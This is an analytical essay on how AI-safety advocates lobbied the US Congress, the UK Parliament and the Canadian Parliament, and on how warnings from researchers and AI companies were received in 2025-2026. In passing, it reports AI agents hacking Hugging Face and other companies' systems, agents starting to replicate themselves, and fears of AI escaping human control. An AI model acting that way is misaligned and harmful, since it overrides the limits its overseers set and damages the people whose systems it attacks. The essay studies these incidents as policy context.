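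Wasil's briefings were not quite open, because he listed loss of control among other dangers and rarely made it his main point. He says he would give it more weight if he did it again. Many staffers still seemed worried about extinction, but they had no plans to work on it and didn't expect their member to either. About one in ten offices was considering a leading part in AI legislation, which would be five to seven offices if he never visited the same one twice. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, and he believes finding such allies was most of what the trip achieved.

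A reader who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington objected that offices hire staffers partly for their skill at seeming to listen, and that the other hundred items on a staffer's list have advocates too. Another objection was that committees decide which bills advance, so a friendly office may not matter much. Wasil agreed about committees. Like García Martínez, he gave less weight to politeness than to what people did afterwards, such as sending him drafts or introducing colleagues. These actions are better evidence because they take some effort, but they followed only a minority of his meetings.

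### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023 to give Congress the draft legislation that Wasil had lacked. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported in 2025 that it had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff. He also says the center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. These people must be a small group in the offices and committees that matter for AI, because 406 meetings over seven or eight quarters is only 50 to 60 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members. Hall and Deardorff would expect a lobbyist to concentrate on this group.

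Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could be catastrophically dangerous, or had never heard the argument explained calmly and simply. His organisation also ran expert panels on subjects staffers already cared about, such as AI and education, mainly to meet new offices. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks.

It published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal to Republicans. Under the revised version, developers of the most advanced systems would have to undergo private audits, and a small government office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. The largest data centres would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check who their customers are, and wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to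 report the sales. The bill also covers liability for disasters and emergency powers to stop a system that is escaping control, but it contains no ban. According to Green-Lowe, talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", whereas proposing mandatory audits led to further meetings with more senior staff.

Green-Lowe concedes that almost any group can get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because offices find it easier to humour visitors than to offend them. As other evidence of success, he reports that three offices of influential members accepted edits to bills they were drafting, such as giving a safety office more powers. Several offices also invited the centre to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican whom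 the centre had endorsed, later sent AI company heads a letter of sharp questions that echoed some of the wording of the centre's candidate survey.

None of the edited bills passed, though Congress passed very little that session. Outsiders can't check the edits, because Green-Lowe says naming the offices would breach Washington's norms. Kean's letter is public, but it's weak evidence that anyone changed his mind, because he had promised to promote AI safety before he won the endorsement.

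Green-Lowe wrote this account as part of a funding appeal, which gave him a strong reason to present the results favourably. He had failed to get more money from the field's traditional donors and warned that the centre would have to close within 30 days. He blames the shortfall on a movement that he says spends too much on research and too little on advocacy. The centre's legal form may also have limited its funding, because it had chosen to be a type of non-profit that can campaign for particular laws and candidates, and charities can often give such groups only limited sums. Or donors may have thought the centre had achieved too little, since its 406 meetings had not led to a law.

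Green-Lowe replies to that last criticism that Congress acts on its own timetable, so advocates need a plan and contacts ready for when a disaster makes members want to act. He thinks the movement wasted one such opportunity in the spring of 2023, when warnings from Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman alarmed Congress but nobody had a concrete policy to offer. Wasil's experience of being asked for a bill he didn't have supports this. So does a remark by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, in AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

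### ControlAI and PauseAI in Washington

ControlAI has worked in the US since mid-2025 and asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence, which Green-Lowe thought Congress would not discuss. In its funding plan, ControlAI reports that it briefed 18 members of Congress in person and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. The 18 are about 3 per cent of members, and the offices are around one in six if each belonged to a different member. ControlAI had one adviser for most of that time and a second for the last month. Asking for a ban evidently doesn't prevent an organisation from getting meetings, although an office may agree to one before it knows what the visitor will ask for.

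ControlAI doesn't appear to have published a conversion rate for the US, whereas in Britain it reported that nearly half of those it briefed had signed a statement. On its US web page, it reports over 100 briefings for members and staff and over 195,000 messages from constituents, but not how many members then took a public position. It lists public statements and congressional hearings among the results it expects to achieve with a larger budget. Its briefing totals are also hard to compare, because one counts members and offices while the other combines members and staff.

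PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to halt frontier AI development, sends constituents to meet with congressional offices. At a 2026 conference in Washington, it trained volunteers from across the country, including Idaho and Alaska, and arranged congressional meetings for at least 60 people. The volunteers asked offices to support a treaty and publicly acknowledge extinction risk. They also had a more moderate request ready, to support a bipartisan bill on evaluating AI risks by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, told the volunteers that a staffer had asked him whether they were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy had answered that it would obviously be dumb for the US to pause alone, and that it should negotiate, as it did in the Cold War. The staffer reportedly found this worth thinking about.

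One volunteer who worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that also argues for an international halt, met staffers from four Democratic offices. One staffer asked how soon superintelligence might arrive, and another asked about dealings with the AI companies, which PauseAI avoids. Representative Veronica Escobar had planned to attend one meeting, but because of a vote she only dropped in to say hello. The volunteer thought the meetings had made some progress but admitted that staffers are hard to read. One local organiser had a clearer result, as he won the support of his representative's office after following up for weeks.

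### How Congress differs from Westminster

García Martínez spoke to a parliamentarian in nine out of ten of her first briefings. In the US, ControlAI briefed about five offices for every member it met. Members of Congress have more staff than British MPs, so an advocate usually has to persuade a staffer, who must then persuade the member. When an office stays silent, an outsider can't tell whether the staffer was unconvinced, the staffer never passed on the warning, or the member heard it and declined to act.

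Staffers can also do more for an advocate than an overworked MP can, since they draft bills and know which colleagues might support them. But a request to support a bill is harder to meet than a request to sign a short statement, which a British MP can do after a 45-minute meeting. Congressional offices often asked Green-Lowe what other interest groups thought of his policy, because most will support a bill only if they think it can pass.

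Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but a committee normally has to take it up before the full chamber votes, and the majority party chooses the committee chairs. PauseAI therefore gave its volunteers separate requests to make of members of relevant committees, such as holding a hearing on extinction risk. The MIRI employee's group could make little use of these requests because it met only Democrats, while Republicans controlled the committees.

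Taking a public position is also riskier for an American legislator, at least a Republican one. A British member who signed ControlAI's statement was asking ministers to keep a promise, while a Republican who repeats the warning contradicts President Trump. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, Trump replied, "No, I don't have any," according to Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. He said he was concerned about failing to win the AI race. The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, told CNN that regulating in an emergency session would mean losing that race to China. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, nevertheless called for a special session on AI. Democrats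 risk less by speaking out, but they disagree about whether to ban superintelligence or settle for safety reviews and reporting rules.

The rivalry with China also means that a warning can backfire, because a legislator who comes to believe that superintelligence would be enormously powerful may conclude that America must build it first. Beall (2025) tried to prevent that conclusion in written testimony to a House committee. He said the US was in two races, a familiar one with China for commercial dominance and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". In the same month, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* was cautiously optimistic that decision-makers might be rising to the challenge. But fifteen months later, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was in recess and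 politicians were busy with other things.

### Canada

ControlAI's only employee in Canada, who had no previous experience in policy, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. If all 89 sat in the federal Parliament, which has 343 MPs and 105 senators, they made up about a fifth of its members. ControlAI also says that in February this employee held more meetings with representatives than any other advocate or corporate lobbyist. Canadian lobbyists must report their arranged meetings with MPs and senators every month, so outsiders can check this claim more easily than any comparable one about Westminster or Washington. But the claim covers only one month, which ControlAI chose.

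The Canadian Parliament then held several hearings on AI risk. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* says that ControlAI's work led to them. The witnesses included Andrea Miotti, Connor Leahy and Canada officer Samuel Buteau, all of ControlAI. Others were Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, and AI researcher David Krueger.

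ControlAI probably had some influence on these hearings, since a committee that took up the subject unprompted would be unlikely to call three witnesses from one small foreign campaign. A stronger claim would require knowing which members proposed the hearings and whether ControlAI had briefed them beforehand. Unlike signing a statement, a hearing requires members to spend time on the subject and question witnesses on the record. But it doesn't commit them to agreeing with what they hear, and most of the witnesses ControlAI names already shared its concern.

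In Canada, where ControlAI had one local employee, its private meetings were followed by formal proceedings within months. Although ControlAI had far more contact with Congress than Wasil did, it has claimed nothing similar there. This may be because a Canadian committee can take up a new subject more easily, or because fewer people compete for Canadian members' attention. ControlAI expects to do well in countries where that competition is weaker.

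### Geoffrey Hinton's closed briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders first held a public event, a livestreamed panel at the Capitol on 29 April 2026 with Tegmark, Krueger and two Chinese experts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), he complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. After the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, he planned a private briefing. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it would be bipartisan and cover what Sanders called AI's "extraordinary dangers". *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the announced speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

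They met senators and representatives behind closed doors on 16 September. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), nobody gave sworn testimony and there is no transcript, because this was a briefing and not a formal hearing. Outsiders know only what participants told reporters. When asked how long Congress had to put safeguards in place, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." In NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), he also calls the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" and says that AI is now designing better AI and that this will get out of control unless people slow it down.

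Sanders had invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean report that draws on NBC News, names John Kennedy of Louisiana as the only Republican there. Afterwards Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that these were the last few minutes to gain meaningful control over AI agents that were starting to replicate themselves. Sanders was pleased to find a growing sense of urgency among members. In Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, the Democratic representative Ted Lieu compares recent events to science fiction and insists that humans must control AI, not the reverse.

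Most of these strong statements are poor evidence that the briefing changed anyone's mind. Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began, and Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence almost two weeks before Hinton spoke. Warren may have become more alarmed, but she had chosen to attend, and nobody recorded what she thought that morning before the briefing.

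Kennedy's reaction is more informative because his party's leaders were playing down the danger. He said that humanity could be at risk if AI became an independent species superior to humans, and that even a 1 per cent chance of this would have to be taken seriously. He also said he didn't think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. A member can accept nearly everything an advocate says about the risk and still expect no action. Kennedy had experienced this directly when he asked for unanimous consent in the Senate to pass a bill on keeping AI agents under human control. This shortcut fails if one senator objects, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, did.

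### Private concern and the public record

The documents Congress publishes don't always reflect members' private concern. Green-Lowe says a few members and many staffers worked hard to get a full assessment of catastrophic risk into two congressional reports on AI. In the final versions, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence.

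In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access while the press and the public could not assess what the executives said. The report that followed emphasised funding and included little on guardrails. Schumer blamed Republicans for the failure of later bills, but Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed, because few people understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act.

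Their criticism also applies to Sanders's briefing and ControlAI's meetings. Voters should hear the warnings if they are sound, and critics should be able to answer any that are exaggerated. Privacy does have one clear benefit, since it lets members admit how little they know. A private briefing therefore seems a reasonable way to begin, as long as a public hearing follows.

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI" two weeks after Hinton's visit. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, wanted developers to face the same liability as other manufacturers whose faulty products hurt people. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat whose office PauseAI volunteers had visited, said voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure. Several senators supported more public reporting of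 AI incidents. None of the remarks Krishnan reports is about extinction. The senators may have doubted that risk or preferred to discuss problems for which the law already has remedies. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Staffers were also discussing a bipartisan Senate bill in private. In September, Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were both commenting on an unpublished draft. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the bill would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a narrower subject than humans losing control of AI. OpenAI remained the most supportive of the talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Without the successive drafts, an outsider can't tell whether a company or an advocate persuaded a staffer to change a line.

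Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) suggests that some sceptical Republicans may help them regulate AI, but that they will face Trump's opposition and the slow pace of legislation. The change makes the advocates' earlier meetings more important, because Democratic members who could offer only sympathy in 2026 will be able to schedule hearings and decide which bills their committees consider.

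## How the wording and the speaker affect the response

ControlAI put the word "extinction" in the first sentence of its British statement. In his 2023 meetings with congressional staffers, Akash Wasil usually listed loss of control among other dangers. Both got plenty of meetings, so access doesn't show which wording works better. Advocates disagree sharply about this, and most of their evidence is anecdotal. Policymakers also respond to who is speaking, and in 2026 some of the most prominent warnings came from inside the AI companies.

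### The case for naming the danger

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, argues that advocates should plainly name the danger that actually worries them. By courage he means what people say, not how forcefully they say it, so an advocate can still politely tell a senator that there is no need to agree. Someone lacks this courage if they fear superintelligence but talk to an official about terrorists making bioweapons, or if they think the danger is large but say it deserves attention even if the chance is tiny.

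Soares thinks listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they will treat a belief as shameful if the advocate seems ashamed of it. They also notice when a request doesn't fit the danger. People who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, so an official who hears that combination may suspect a hidden motive. Talking about milder concerns takes up time that could have gone to the main one. It may also make officials trust the advocate less later, because an official who has heard only about bioweapons will wonder why nobody mentioned extinction before.

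He also thinks advocates underestimate politicians. At a dinner in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. Their boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

ControlAI's experience in Britain led it to a similar view. García Martínez warns that an advocate who changes the message to please one party will lose people's trust once they notice the inconsistency. Lawmakers also can't legislate against a danger nobody has told them about.

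Soares based much of his optimism on the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. This is a good result for such a blunt book, but Soares was also asking readers to preorder it. He admits that most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had been willing to do so publicly when he wrote the post.

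### The case for asking for less

Advocates who take the inside approach argue that credibility is scarce, that policymakers tend to dismiss extreme claims, and that a modest law is better than none. Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy proposed mandatory audits, had seen congressional meetings end quickly when someone mentioned a ban.

The two sides disagree about the lessons of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Soares had advised friends who were helping to draft it to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them later told him that the veto proved him wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares drew the opposite lesson from what politicians were saying about regulation. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that it would set America behind China, and JD Vance that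 it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares thought this showed that politicians saw an attempt to regulate a normal industry and had missed the point about extinction. He concedes that the episode doesn't settle the argument, since each side could fit it to what it already believed.

A commenter on Soares's post asked whose mind a stronger bill would have changed, given that AI companies and investors had lobbied against the weaker one. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass, but had wanted it because it would improve the public debate and matter more if it became law. A few months later, in September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This supports the drafter's prediction about what could pass. But SB 53 doesn't stop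 anyone from building superintelligence, so Soares could accept the prediction and still think the law misses the main danger.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with Soares that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed, but he objects to presenting the danger as obvious. A listener who doesn't find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're an idiot, and may not voice their real objections. Shlegeris tries to signal that some of his claims, such as that AI is very important, are easier to accept than others, such as that an AI might want to take things from people.

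García Martínez follows similar advice. She believes advocates should be open about how certain they are of each claim and admit when a question falls outside their expertise, because in Parliament "confidence is cheap and often suspect". Soares also says he never wanted anyone to pretend something is obvious when they don't think it is, so the two sides disagree less about how to speak than their slogans suggest.

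Some people hedge because they are unsure what should happen. One commenter spoke for those who put the risk nearer 25 per cent than 90 and fear that a badly designed halt could make things worse. He compared the call to stop AI with leftists in Iran who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime, although much depended on how it ended. For someone with this view, speaking plainly includes stating these doubts. If every expert followed Soares's advice, lawmakers would therefore hear different messages and might take the differences as a reason to wait.

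Another commenter worried that people have learned to ignore arguments about tiny chances of enormous disasters. Soares replied that advocates who retreat to that argument do a lot of damage, because few people who have studied the subject think the chance is small. Some politicians still reason from a small chance, as Senator Kennedy did when he spoke of a 1 per cent chance after Hinton's briefing.

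### What the signatures settle

Insiders predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", and at times García Martínez believed them. The text has since received more than 100 signatures. She now asks how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and she wants much more evidence to drop a core message than to change a detail.

The prediction was clearly wrong, but the signatures don't show that plain wording works better than mild wording. Nobody offered a comparable group of members a text without the word, so nobody knows whether ControlAI would have collected more or fewer signatures that way.

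Signing ControlAI's statement was also less daring than it sounds, because the statement attributes the warning to experts and asks only for regulation that the government had already promised. García Martínez says that ControlAI began arguing for a ban as members came to understand the issue. The campaign was therefore open about the danger from the start but introduced its remedy gradually. This may help explain why so many British parliamentarians signed the statement while no member of Congress would publicly endorse Soares's book. Someone who endorses a book whose title states its conclusion seems to vouch for that conclusion.

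The signatures also aren't evidence for or against the inside approach's main claim, which is about passing laws. The inside approach is ahead on legislation, because California has passed a modest law and nobody has yet passed one against superintelligence. Its critics would answer that laws like California's don't address the greatest danger.

### Why the speaker matters

Lawmakers can rarely check a claim about advanced AI, so they have to judge the person making it. As in the persuasion account of lobbying, that means asking how much the speaker knows and what the speaker would gain if others believed the warning.

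A scientist such as Hinton has technical expertise, and since leaving Google he has had no employer's AI products to promote. But he no longer sees what the companies are training, and a great scientist can still be a poor forecaster. Advocates have less technical standing and are paid to warn about AI risk, so ControlAI's advisers start with the experts' statement rather than their own opinions.

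Company employees know what the newest models can do. One who resigns may give up a great deal of money, which is hard to explain as self-interest, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the rest of the staff agree. Chief executives know at least as much and have the most at stake. Their warnings can sound like an admission, since few people in business call their own product dangerous, but they can also sound like advertising. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that sceptics think companies talk about the threat to humanity partly to make their products seem all-powerful.

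### Sam Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the Senate two very different messages about regulation. On 16 May 2023, he told a Judiciary subcommittee that AI could "go quite wrong". He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Senators welcomed this, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

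Even at that hearing, the most extreme risk barely came up. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He didn't mention extinction, though he signed the statement about extinction risk two weeks later.

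On 8 May 2025, Sam Altman testified to the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked what would happen to America's lead if the country adopted a European system in which the government had to approve AI in advance. Altman said that would be disastrous and asked for a single, light-touch federal framework.

Prior approval is very close to the licensing he had proposed two years earlier. He may have changed his mind as Chinese competitors improved or as he thought harder about how licensing would work. But President Trump, who opposed regulation, was now in office, and a delay would have hurt OpenAI more than in 2023. The testimony doesn't show which reason mattered most.

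In September 2026 Altman moved back towards caution. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). A lawmaker who had followed his changes in position could reasonably treat a chief executive's general support for regulation as weak evidence of which rules the company will accept.

### The charge of regulatory capture

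Critics of AI companies' warnings often say the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated industry. Complying with a complicated law requires lawyers, auditors and safety staff. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for them, but a new competitor may not be able to, so a large company can gain from a rule that also costs it money.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which the company's co-founder Jack Clark had described his fear of AI. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

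Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to hurt them. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but it is less convincing against another version of the charge, in which the leading companies agree to slow down together and persuade governments to hold everyone else to the same pace, making it harder for rivals to catch up. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a conservative opinion column, raises this worry and calls the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "dubious".

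Stock market reactions are some evidence that the warnings are not only advertising. ABC News reports that share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei called for slower development, because a slower expansion of AI could reduce demand for chips and data centres. The evidence is limited, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet sold shares to the public, and a warning that hurts chipmakers may still help the company that gives it. A company that gains from a warning may also be right about the risk. How a company acts when legislators draft a particular clause is a better guide to its intentions than its public warnings.

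### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Townhall reports that over 1,300 employees signed it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. They said that industry, government and society might need the option of having more time to deal with emerging risks, and warned that competition strongly pressures companies not to slow down alone.

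On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the early stage of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. ETV Bharat reports that more than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next day. In the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon also says that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words to sound reasonable in the press, but admit their fears in private. If so, people at the companies use mild wording to protect their credibility, as some advocates do.

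Coxon's posts caused far more alarm than the cautious letter from over 1,300 of his peers. That seems to support Soares, because Coxon named the danger bluntly. But Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says his warning came when worrying developments were already piling up, so timing probably mattered too. It may also have helped that he had just quit his job and that experienced campaigners quickly spread his message.

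Two current Anthropic employees backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, though he said current models pose relatively little risk. Samuel Marks wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes both. Their support makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

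Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* quotes a passage in which he added that progress would still seem fast. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more. This danger is nearer and more concrete than extinction, and people will be able to check the forecast within a year. Altman and Elon Musk soon said they agreed that development should slow.

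Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, did not think this went far enough. His *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* argues that slowing down would not reduce the danger and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide. Coxon was more hopeful about slowing down. According to a report by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, he said that a slower pace could bring the risk to zero, but only with radical action. He also admitted that he found it hard to describe specific ways AI might kill everyone and that he needed to work on this. Because he was speaking as an expert, people expected him to explain how it could happen.

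### How American officials answered

Members of Congress responded to Coxon within a day. Cruz told a television audience that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". He recalled asking Musk on his podcast how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and said Musk had answered 10 to 20 per cent. The Democratic representative Ted Lieu called the resignation another reason to pass his bipartisan bill on an AI "kill switch", and his colleague Lori Trahan said it was time for Congress to act. International Business Times presents these reactions as a demand for urgent action from across the political spectrum.

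Most of these people already wanted AI legislation, so their statements don't show that Coxon changed their minds. The most interesting case is Cruz, who asked Musk about killer robots in January 2025. Soares found Cruz a bit dismissive, but took it as a good sign that he had raised the subject at all. Twenty months later, Cruz was using Musk's answer to explain his own concern. A plain warning may have little visible effect when a politician first hears it but still matter after an event makes it believable. But Cruz had also watched AI agents break into companies' systems over the summer, and that alone may have been enough to alarm him.

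Trump answered on 14 September in a series of social media posts, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post, quoted by indy100, he blamed the hoax on the "Radical Left" and compared it to warnings about global warming. Supporters of the inside approach had feared that a blunt warning would become a party issue in this way. But the split was not purely partisan. The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'* reports that Bernie Sanders was due to appear with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, at an event on "pro-human" AI the day after Trump's posts.

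Trump also attacked Amodei personally for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. On the same day, the Journal quotes Vice President Vance as saying that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many AI companies begged the government to regulate them. Trump thought the rules would ruin the companies, while Vance seemed to suspect that the companies wanted some hidden advantage, but both distrusted the request because of who was making it.

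Soares had argued that Vance saw earlier proposals as a way to protect big companies because nobody had explained the real danger. By September 2026 many people had explained it, including the companies' own leaders, but Vance was still suspicious. Within days he had softened his view of Amodei, saying that everyone he knew thought Amodei was earnest and not seeking regulatory capture, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. He still rejected regulation. He said a company that thinks it is building Frankenstein should stop and give other businesses the tools to defend themselves.

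A chief executive who warns about AI risk has difficulty answering the demand to stop building AI. The usual reply is that less careful competitors would carry on, which is why Amodei wants governments to coordinate the industry and talk to China. That may be true, but an official who accepts it has to trust a company that continues to do what it calls dangerous. Hinton or an advocate at ControlAI doesn't face this objection.

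Miotti lists Vance's remark as a sign of growing political momentum for a ban, which is misleading because Vance was telling companies to restrain themselves and not ask the government to regulate them. Miotti also presents the call for a ban by more than 70 British parliamentarians as a response to Coxon, since it came three days after his warning. But Alex Sobel had introduced his bill on the day Coxon resigned, so its supporters had a reason to act then regardless of the warning.

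Two weeks after calling the risk a hoax, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. Among other duties, it committed each developer to let outside evaluators work inside its laboratories. Amodei's essay had already proposed such evaluators, and Townhall says that industry helped to shape the accord and prefers it to years of rule-making. The president therefore responded quickly to the companies' warnings, but with measures that the companies had largely offered themselves.

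The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that some researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further than their employers and publicly endorsed a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Support from inside the industry didn't noticeably improve the bill's chances in a Republican Congress.

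### Who funds the advocates

Safety advocates have interests too, and critics have scrutinised their funding. In October 2023 Politico reported on a network of AI advisers in Washington backed by Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its money helped the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service place fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from existing harms, such as bias, to speculative disasters. They also feared that the network would encourage licensing rules that favoured OpenAI and Anthropic, with which the foundation had ties.

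Horizon defended itself by saying that it doesn't push particular policies and that the fellows work for the offices that host them. Even if that is true, a donor can have influence without giving instructions. On Hall and Deardorff's subsidy account, a free expert lets an overstretched office do more on the expert's subject, whatever the expert's opinions. The same applies to industry money. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. An official who is wary of one arrangement should be wary of both, and should at least know who pays the adviser.

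The charge resurfaced after Coxon resigned. Sacks argued that Coxon had revealed no hidden document or incident and that existing advocacy groups had spread his message. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter sympathetic to Sacks's view, says that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, so someone must have briefed the paper in advance. It also says that the first three people to share the thread with a comment did so within 15 minutes and all belonged to AI policy groups.

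Amuse on X also says that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended grants to two of the groups in 2025: $516,000 to Encode AI and over $2 million to the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. The newsletter suggests that these ties compromise the groups' independence, although it concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's posts.

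The grants, if the newsletter reported them correctly, suggest that an organised movement helped spread the warning. They are much weaker evidence that the movement serves Anthropic, because Coxon's thread accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and a ban on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of any shares Tallinn still holds. Advocacy groups exist to spread messages they agree with, and it isn't surprising that people who follow AI safety for a living noticed a resignation quickly.

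According to Hindustan Times, Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he sees himself as saying publicly what researchers already discuss in private. That partly answers Sacks's complaint that Coxon revealed nothing new.

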